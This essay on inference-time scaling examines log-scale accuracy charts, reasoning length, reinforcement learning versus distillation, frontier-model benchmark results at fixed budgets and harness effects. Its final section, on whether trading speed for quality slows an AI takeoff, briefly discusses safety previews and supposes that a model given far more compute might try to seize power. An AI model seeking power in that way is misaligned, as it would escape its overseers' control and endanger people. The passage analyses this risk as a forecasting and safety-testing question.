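OpenAI's chart for o1 plotted accuracy on the AIME against computation per answer, and the points lay close to a straight line. By the reading in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundredfold increase in computation took o1 from around 20 per cent to around 80. But the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so equal distances along it multiplied the computation by equal amounts. Such a line has the equation

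accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(tokens),

where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Here b is about 30, so ten more points always take about 2.15 times as many tokens. The table applies this rule to an invented model that scores 20 per cent with 1,000 tokens and writes 100 tokens a second.

| Accuracy | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 30% | 2,150 | 22 seconds |
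| 50% | 10,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 70% | 46,400 | 7 minutes 44 seconds |
| 80% | 100,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds |

Raising accuracy from 20 to 30 per cent takes 12 extra seconds, while raising it from 70 to 80 per cent takes nearly nine extra minutes. If the same model ran ten times faster, its owner could either reach the same accuracy in a tenth of the time or gain 30 percentage points in the same time.

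The line can't stay straight, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. It is the middle of an S-curve. The psychologists' equation relating accuracy to time also gives an S-curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a straight stretch is compatible with a ceiling well below 100 per cent.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that a logarithmic axis makes progress from added inference computation look better than it is. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, a chart of results on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI made the two models look fairly close together, although o3's best result used more than 1,000 times as much computation as o1 had used on its low setting. That result cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could do the same work for about $3.

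Forethought also compares o1's line with the results of Brown and colleagues, who ran models repeatedly. Their lines were about as straight between 20 and 80 per cent, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model is doing anything cleverer than retrying. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence. Moving the whole curve to the left only divides the resources needed by a constant. Running the same model on faster chips has exactly this effect if the axis shows elapsed time.

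### A compute wall in competitive programming

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, found a similar trend while training Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, to solve programming contest problems. Across successive versions tested on 456 hard problems, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens per answer. But each version came from a different stage of training, so the later ones had more training as well as longer answers. The trend therefore does not show how much one finished model would gain from a larger token budget. The researchers describe it as a pattern in their own experiments, not a universal law.

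They found that earlier training in a related skill could raise the model's accuracy at any given number of tokens. They first trained the model to judge whether a program was correct, which raised the share of approved programs that were correct from 78 per cent to about 89 per cent. After further training to write programs, this model reached an accuracy of about 38 per cent with roughly 70,000 tokens per answer. A model without the preparation levelled off at about 33 per cent with a similar number of tokens, so the preparation had improved the quality of the thinking rather than the amount.

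Changing how the reward treated length also made the line steeper. At first, a correct solution just under 90,000 tokens earned the full reward and one just over that limit earned nothing. The researchers then reduced the reward gradually between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, so that a correct solution of 75,000 tokens earned half. Wrong answers still earned nothing at any length, so the change did not reward giving up early on hard problems.

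Training models on longer chains soon required too much computation. In ordinary attention, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the attention computation. With answers averaging about 100,000 tokens, a training step took around four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, so a thousand steps would take more than five months.

Zhang and colleagues got past this limit by dividing the work among 16 threads. In each thread, the model writes a program, judges it several times, and revises it using one of the unfavourable verdicts, for up to 16 rounds. The system submits the program with the most favourable verdicts. If programs tie, it picks the one from the earlier round, because a mistaken criticism can turn a correct program into a wrong one. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, and its single submission was correct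 as often as a set of 16 ordinary attempts included at least one correct program. It also outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

If an ordinary attempt takes 70,000 tokens, 16 attempts take about 1.1 million. The system therefore used about seven times as many tokens to match what a perfect verifier could have achieved by picking among 16 attempts. Speed also depends on how much of the work runs in parallel. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain of 7.6 million tokens would take 21 hours, while 16 threads with equal shares would take about 80 minutes.

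### Past the best length

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues tried a simpler way to make a model think longer. Whenever their model, s1, produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced the marker with "Wait" and let the model continue. This technique, called budget forcing, raised s1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 per cent.

Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) recount in *Thinking Long, but Short* that two, four or six extra rounds helped s1, but that too many made it repeat itself in a loop. They find that the best reasoning length depends on both the model and the problem, and that accuracy falls beyond it.

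Their remedy is to limit how much of its earlier text the model can see. It keeps the question, its first round of reasoning and the shortest of its later rounds, because a model that has gone wrong tends to write at length while trying to recover. They tested this on two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Accuracy was higher and steadier than with budget forcing over a wide range of lengths. At least part of the decline therefore came from leaving too much of the model's own text in view. The new method also raised the maximum accuracy, which more time under budget forcing could not do.

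Models also differ in how well they use long chains. Agarwal and colleagues sorted each model's solutions into short and long ones, using only problems where it had produced both. The table shows the percentage of each that were correct.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| DAPO-32B | 80 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
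| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| R1-32B | 92 | 62 | 33 | 34 |

The researchers say the first three models have short reasoning horizons, because their longer solutions are never more accurate, and the other three have long horizons, because their longer solutions do better on hard problems. But that difference is large only for Qwen3-32B, and for R1-32B it is a single point. The researchers attribute the horizons to training, and say GRPO and similar methods produce short ones. But R1-32B learned its reasoning from R1, which they put in the short-horizon group.

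The table also can't show what would happen if a model had to think for longer. Wickelgren's warning about sorting responses by how long they took applies here too. A model may think for longer because it is struggling, so longer responses can be wrong more often even if the extra thinking didn't cause the errors. Budget forcing is a better test because the experimenter decides when to add time.

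On some tasks, models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Gema and colleagues designed several kinds of such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One kind asks how many pieces of fruit someone with an apple and an orange has, but includes an irrelevant probability about their varieties. With more reasoning, some models tried to use the probability. Another kind asks for a prediction from data that contain misleading correlations, and longer reasoning could lead a model to abandon a sensible first guess. Because the researchers built these tasks to make models fail, the results don't show how often ordinary questions cause such failures.

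### Puzzles with very long answers

Researchers at Apple reported a more general failure in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. On the smallest puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on somewhat larger puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens to spare. Giving them the solution method helped little.

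Critics replied that some of the puzzles required more text than the models could produce. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the Apple researchers asked for every move. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, while the models had a limit of 64,000. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the best-known reply, found that models could write a short program that prints the whole solution. He also showed that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, on which the models had scored zero, had no solution.

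Scoring a whole list of moves as right or wrong is also severe. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will get all 1,023 moves for ten discs right only 36 per cent of the time, even if its method is correct.

But output limits don't explain all the results. One of the models could write out the 31 moves for five discs but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. River-crossing puzzles are probably rarer in its training data. If so, the model was hindered less by the number of steps than by not knowing a familiar method, and more tokens alone would not have supplied one.

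### Did training add anything new?

Reasoning models gain more from long chains of thought than their base models do, but researchers disagree about why. Training may have taught them new ways to reason, or it may have made them more reliable at using methods the base models already had.

Yue and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the trained models'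 abilities came from their base models and were limited by them.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 questions it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution reached the right answer by valid reasoning.

The way the training works explains why a model can lose rare solutions. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and gets eight attempts at it during training. All eight will fail 92 per cent of the time, and then nothing reinforces the rare correct approach. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and may make that approach rarer still. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) finds that losses are concentrated on such problems. Zhou reduced these losses by training normally on problems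 with enough correct attempts and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the others. This method outperformed ordinary GRPO both with one attempt and with many.

Some of the evidence is thin, including a test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B's accuracy in one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while its coverage with 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one problem. The result fits the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, but it can't support the book's stronger claim that training lets a model solve essentially no problems the base model couldn't already solve.

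Other experiments have found new abilities. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had done worst. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all of 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary training, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it could solve before. Total coverage measures only the net effect of these gains and losses, so it can fall while a model is learning to solve new problems.

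But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Given another 256 attempts, it would solve about two in five of the problems it had failed, without any training. The paper's second experiment avoids this difficulty. When the researchers updated the model only on problems in the group with no correct answers in eight attempts, its coverage with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on hard tests.

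Both sides agree that if no attempt ever succeeds, the model has no success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training then needs some outside structure, such as a suitable order of problems, before rewards can help. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about the dispute as a whole, arguing that a reward alone can make rare behaviour common, but that new abilities come from combining the reward with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, tools or fresh information. AlphaGo Zero had such a search, while the models that Yue and colleagues tested mostly had to rely on their own samples.

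Time can also replace some of the training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that uses extra computation to get better answers from a base model without changing its parameters. With this method, the base model nearly matched a GRPO-trained version on the kind of problem used in the training, and sometimes beat it on other kinds. This is hard to explain if the training had mainly added abilities the base model lacked.

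The difference between new and more reliable abilities matters less under Bostrom's definition of quality, which depends on what a mind can do in practice. If nobody can check the answers, a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts can't usefully solve it, while a trained version that succeeds half the time can, even if all its solutions are ones the base model could occasionally produce. Whether training adds new abilities matters more for predicting how far the method can go, because a process that only makes existing abilities reliable must eventually run out of them. Most of the public evidence comes from models that are far smaller than those at the leading companies and were trained with much less reinforcement learning.

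### Longer reasoning or better reasoning?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from reasoning at greater length. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths and extended it back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the gain from better reasoning at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

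| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the hardest MATH questions, the longest chains were up to 30 times as long as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much. Ord stresses that users pay this cost with every question, whereas a company pays for training once. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier suggested a more even split, with about half the gain coming from training. They had compared the older model with the newer one with its thinking switched off, but the newer model still wrote about twice as much, which Ord's method corrects for.

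Ord's figures describe one pair of models from one company, and he says that comparisons between generations of reasoning models would be more informative. The division between training and length is also less clean than his percentages suggest. The older model would probably have gained little from writing 30 times as much, because it had not been trained to use such long chains. The 28-point gain on MATH therefore needed both the training and the tokens. Ord recognises that training made long chains productive, but his table counts the whole joint gain under length. The numbers are best read as a measure of what users would lose if they kept the trained model and cut its thinking short.

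*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises a different objection to treating rising token counts as a sign of costly progress. Newer models use more tokens partly because they take on bigger jobs. Suppose one model uses 10,000 tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and a later model uses 100,000 for work that takes ten hours. Relative to the person, both models have the same cost and the same speed advantage. Redwood Research suggests that progress depends on extra thinking only when a model's cost rises as a share of the human cost. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on extra thinking in this sense, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

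Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how much more reinforcement learning can improve models. Ord estimated from the slopes of OpenAI's published charts that it takes about 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and that better training methods could change the slope. It cites a comparison in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older one, though the comparison used far less computation than OpenAI did.

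### Passing reasoning on to smaller models

Epoch AI's main reply is that the extra time and computation long reasoning takes need not be permanent. Developers can train another model on solutions that a large model reached slowly. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller open models to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone. The table gives accuracy in a single attempt.

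| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 9.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored more than 25 points higher on the AIME than its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, and even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model outscored that counterpart. Imitating a better reasoner worked much better than trial and error. Yue and colleagues found the same difference in coverage, since distilled models could solve problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts, while reinforcement learning had no such effect in their tests. The distilled models got this new ability from a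 much larger model.

However, the small models still write long chains of thought, because DeepSeek trained them to reason as R1 does rather than to give its conclusions immediately. AlphaGo Zero's network came closer to giving conclusions immediately, since it learned to choose in one pass the moves that its earlier searches had favoured. The distilled models use less computation mainly because they do less for each token. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model does roughly a fifth of the arithmetic, but the number of steps that must run in sequence may not fall at all.

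The number of steps has also fallen in later models. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell by a factor of about three. The two models differ in many ways besides any distillation, and the comparison can't separate the effects. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, for AI models generally, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

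This affects what a forecaster can infer from a slow result. A model that needs a day to solve a problem may have a successor that solves it in an hour, partly because the successor learned from the first model's solutions. Thinking time can turn into better judgement this way, but only through another round of training, and only for problems the slower model could solve. Epoch AI also expects limits to how far the reasoning can shrink. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, benchmarks probably overstate their ability, and below some size a model may be too small for demanding general work, however good its teacher.

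## Frontier models at fixed budgets and different effort settings

A newer model usually differs from an older one in both its training and how long it reasons, so comparing their scores doesn't show which difference mattered. Experimenters can measure the effect of the model by giving several models the same reasoning budget, and the effect of reasoning time by testing one model at several budgets. In 2026, several organisations published results of both kinds for leading commercial models.

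### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models the same 68 unsolved conjectures. Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open there, he chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

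Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a proof checker could determine whether it had succeeded. It worked alone and without internet access, but had mathematical software and a large collection of older papers. It got one attempt at each conjecture, which ended if it spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. Its other attempts reached the spending limit long before the time limit.

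The same $300 buys more thinking from some models than from others. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI priced Astra at the same rate as the two Claude models, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At that rate, $300 pays for at most six million written tokens. Sol costs about half as much, so it could write about twice as many, but it still solved nothing. Astra's advantage over Sol therefore didn't come from longer thinking. It could have come from a larger network, better data or more reinforcement learning, and any extra training may have partly taught Astra to use a long chain of thought better.

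The budget was also less uniform than Adamczewski and Bloom had planned. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers' software used Sol's prices instead. Attempts that seemed to reach $300 had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. But they couldn't correct the budget displayed to Astra during the attempts. When Astra had spent $300, the display showed about $160, and it might have worked differently if the display had shown that its budget was nearly gone.

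### How much two solutions can support

Two solutions out of 68 is a very small count. A model with an average chance of 3 per cent of solving each problem would still score zero about 13 per cent of the time, so Astra's lead over any one of the other models could be luck.

Repeated attempts make it less likely that Astra solved these problems by luck. Epoch AI ran Astra on them again, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, and each solution cost less than $300. A model with a 75 per cent chance of solving each problem would fail both only about 6 per cent of the time, but all four of the other models failed both. This is fairly strong evidence that Astra is better at these two problems, but much weaker evidence that it is better at mathematics in general, because the comparison covers only problems that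 Astra happened to solve.

The zeros are also hard to interpret because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from earlier in the year, when an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A cheaper or faster model could have an advantage in this kind of work even if its ideas were no better.

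### What the extra money bought

Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt. The budgets and setups varied, so these results don't show how accuracy changes with spending.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
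| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the original run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three further solutions cost an average of about $67,000 each, including failed attempts. The successful attempts at those three problems each cost at least $363, which suggests that a larger budget per attempt helped. Problems 548 and 571 also needed some luck, since Astra failed twice at each.

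On 56 of the remaining problems, Astra made 172 attempts, about three per problem, and failed every time. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so the average chance was probably lower. Astra may still have been able to solve some of these problems, because if it had a one in five chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

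Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from OpenAI's release that month of over 700 proofs. Astra had failed to solve at least 12 of the 17 in the earlier runs, so repeated failure by one model was a poor guide to what AI could do two months later. We can't tell whether a better model or more computation made the difference, because the solutions didn't come from runs with a common budget.

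Problem 1 looks like the strongest evidence for quality superintelligence. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must grow at least in proportion to 2^n, where n is the size of the set. Mathematicians could not settle the question in more than 90 years, and Astra took 27 hours to find that the answer is no.

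But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone missed. They call the argument for problem 74 elementary. A mind could find such an argument through deeper insight or by trying many known techniques faster than people can, and we can't tell which from the result alone. On a first look, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, so it was at least not repeating a single lucky find.

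### The same model with more effort

Many AI companies let users choose how much a reasoning model thinks, with settings such as low, medium, high and max. These labels don't correspond to published numbers of tokens, and one company's "high" may be another's "medium". But researchers can still use them to compare different amounts of thinking by the same trained model.

The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the kind of visual puzzles OpenAI used to test o3. The foundation's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives results for an xAI model at four effort settings, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) does so for an Anthropic model at two.

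| Effort | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.6% | not tested |
| Medium | 61.3% | not tested |
| High | 65.1% | 88.3% |
| Highest | 67.1% | 90.4% |

Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised Grok's score by 39.5 points, more than the 23 points by which it trailed Opus 5 at the highest setting. But almost all of that gain came from the step from low to medium, which more than doubled Grok's score. The next two steps together added only 5.8 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such curves as "typically showing asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases", which means they approach a ceiling, in the terms of the psychologists' equation.

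The results for individual puzzles support this. On a separate public set of 120 puzzles, Grok 4.6 solved 38 at low effort, just over 70 at medium, and 76 at both high and extra-high. It failed the same 33 puzzles at every setting. At extra-high effort, it solved nine puzzles that it had missed at medium but failed a few that it had solved at medium.

Much of this variation may be chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, each solved six of the benchmark's research-level problems, but eight different problems between them. With only one run at each setting, a gain of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that the extra effort helped.

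Other tests show a similar pattern. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points at its best and by 11.4 points at medium effort, so going beyond medium effort added only 1.7 points. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model's cheaper setting was good enough.

The gap between models depends heavily on the task, so we can't reduce a model's quality to one number and compare it with one amount of thinking time. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines many tests into one index, gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 and Opus 5 at maximum effort a score of 63. Opus 5 was far ahead on ARC-AGI-2, however. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* placed GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

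Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* also compares two models at nearly equal cost, $1.86 per task for Grok and $1.79 for Claude. Grok led by 44 to 32 on a different version of the index. Its lead was 35 points on a test of automating office work, but only two on a test of scientific programming. Equal spending can also buy different amounts of reasoning, because Claude Sonnet 5 costs two-thirds more per output token.

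Models that perform about equally well can differ greatly in cost. In July figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost, with both at maximum effort. Terra and Luna, smaller models in the same family as Sol, scored four and eight points below Sol at that setting and cost about 50 and 80 per cent less per task. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore prefer to run a weaker model several times.

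### The same model in two harnesses

A model's harness can matter more than its effort setting. The harness is the program that gives the model its input, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of the earlier text it can still read. It is especially important on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and remembering what happened. Humans can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number humans needed.

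ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises conversations that become too long. The costs are for the whole test.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
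|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort from none to max added 27.5 points to Astra's score. Switching to the adapter added 35.9 points at max effort and 61.5 points with no reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

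The maximum effort setting cost the least in both harnesses, contrary to the usual assumption that more effort means more computation. A model that works out a game sooner probably takes fewer turns, and so rereads its history fewer times. An effort label therefore doesn't measure total computation in a long task, even for the same model.

OpenAI had tested the effect of context management on GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters.

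OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the old harness ran Sol under conditions it had not been trained for.

Sol could reach a higher score in less time because the new harness gave it access to its own earlier work. Similarly, small transformers could track a long list of shuffles only when they could read back each result. Sol's parameters stayed the same, and more speed alone would not have produced the improvement. Running Sol a thousand times faster in the old harness would only have made it lose its reasoning sooner.

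Researchers can easily mistake such a limit for poor reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often understood what one action did but failed to derive a general rule, or solved a level without learning from it. After reviewing this analysis and Sol's attempts, OpenAI concluded that much of Sol's confusion came from the harness. Sol's reasoning was probably also partly at fault, since even after the changes it scored below the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimated for an average human tester.

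According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised harness without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. A common harness tests models under the same conditions, though these may suit some models better than others. The company's own harness is closer to what its customers use, but its results reflect the company's software as well as the model.

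TNW reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement, and even with no reasoning it scored more than four times as high as Sol. But a forecaster who compared the mismatched scores would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the software.

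A harness can also let a model write and run its own programs, as ARC Prize did for Astra during the games in a separate test. For one maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. These programs carried out searches that the model would otherwise have had to do in words. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which puts it somewhere between direct and indirect reach.

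The number of actions also helps distinguish a fast mind from a good one, because a fast machine with a poor method could try thousands of moves while a person considered one. In the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error could not explain how it did better with less experience of the game. However, ARC Prize did not control how long people or models thought between moves, so extra thinking may account for some of the difference.

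### Scores at the top and bottom of the scale

Most of Astra's scores in the adapter are too close to 100 per cent to show what extra effort adds. It scored 99.9 per cent at high effort and 98.6 per cent at max. The drop is more likely due to chance than to thinking longer.

By November, other leading models had this problem too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It gives only one score per model and doesn't name the harness, though GPT-6's 99.95 per cent matches its result with the adapter. On the older ARC-AGI-1, several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5 per cent, so the test can no longer detect any difference in ability between them.

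Weaker models still have room to improve. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, up from 2.11 for Grok 4.6, but it scored nearly six points lower than Grok 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2. FrontierMath Erdős can't distinguish between the four models that scored zero, any of which may have come very close to a proof or made no progress at all.

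## Whether spending speed on quality slows a takeoff

A model given enough time to think may be able to do what its successor will do quickly. If so, each new ability should be slow and expensive when it first appears, and people should have time to notice it before it becomes cheap. After OpenAI released o1, some people who study AI risk argued on these grounds that reasoning models make a sudden takeoff less likely. Critics replied that if a model can't solve a problem reasonably soon, it probably won't solve it at all.

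### An old model as a preview of a new one

The simplest version of the argument is that we can find out what a model trained with 100 times as much computation could do by giving the present model 100 times as much computation per answer.

Such a preview would help with safety testing. Developers usually train a model to be capable first and to refuse harmful requests afterwards, so for a while the model is more capable than any before it and not yet safe. Before training it, they could give the older model, which they have already tested, 100 times its usual computation and ask it to design a dangerous weapon without building it. If it failed, its successor should fail with the usual amount of computation. Dangerous abilities would also tend to appear one at a time as people used more computation on each task, instead of all arriving with the next model.

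An equal exchange is too generous, however. Forethought suggests a rule of thumb based on the board-game experiments and similar work:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Each tenfold increase in inference-time compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training. Giving a model 100 times as much inference-time compute therefore adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 25 times as much training. To match a model with 100 times as much training, the original would need 10^(2/0.7), or about 720 times, as much compute per answer.

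If an older model needs 720 times as long as its successor, previewing a one-minute answer takes 12 hours, and previewing a one-hour answer takes 30 days. GPT-6 Astra spent about 15 hours on each of its two proofs in the original Erdős test. At the same ratio, an older model would need nearly 15 months for each proof unless it could divide the work among copies. The successor would probably be on sale by then, since OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 between September and November. Previews are practical for short tasks and for work that many copies can share, but much less so for long chains of reasoning.

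Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same $300 per conjecture as Astra, so its failures don't show whether it would have found Astra's proofs with 100 times as much. Testing that on all 68 conjectures would cost about $2 million.

A preview can show only what extra thinking makes possible. If researchers find an architecture that does the same work with a hundredth of the computation, the next model may be far better than the old trend implied, so the trend gives only a lower limit on progress. Better software can have a similar effect, as the new harness did for Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

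Some abilities are also dangerous to preview. People can check parts of a weapon design in simulation, but if a model might try to seize power when given 100 times its usual computation, running it that way to find out is unwise.

### A month of human work

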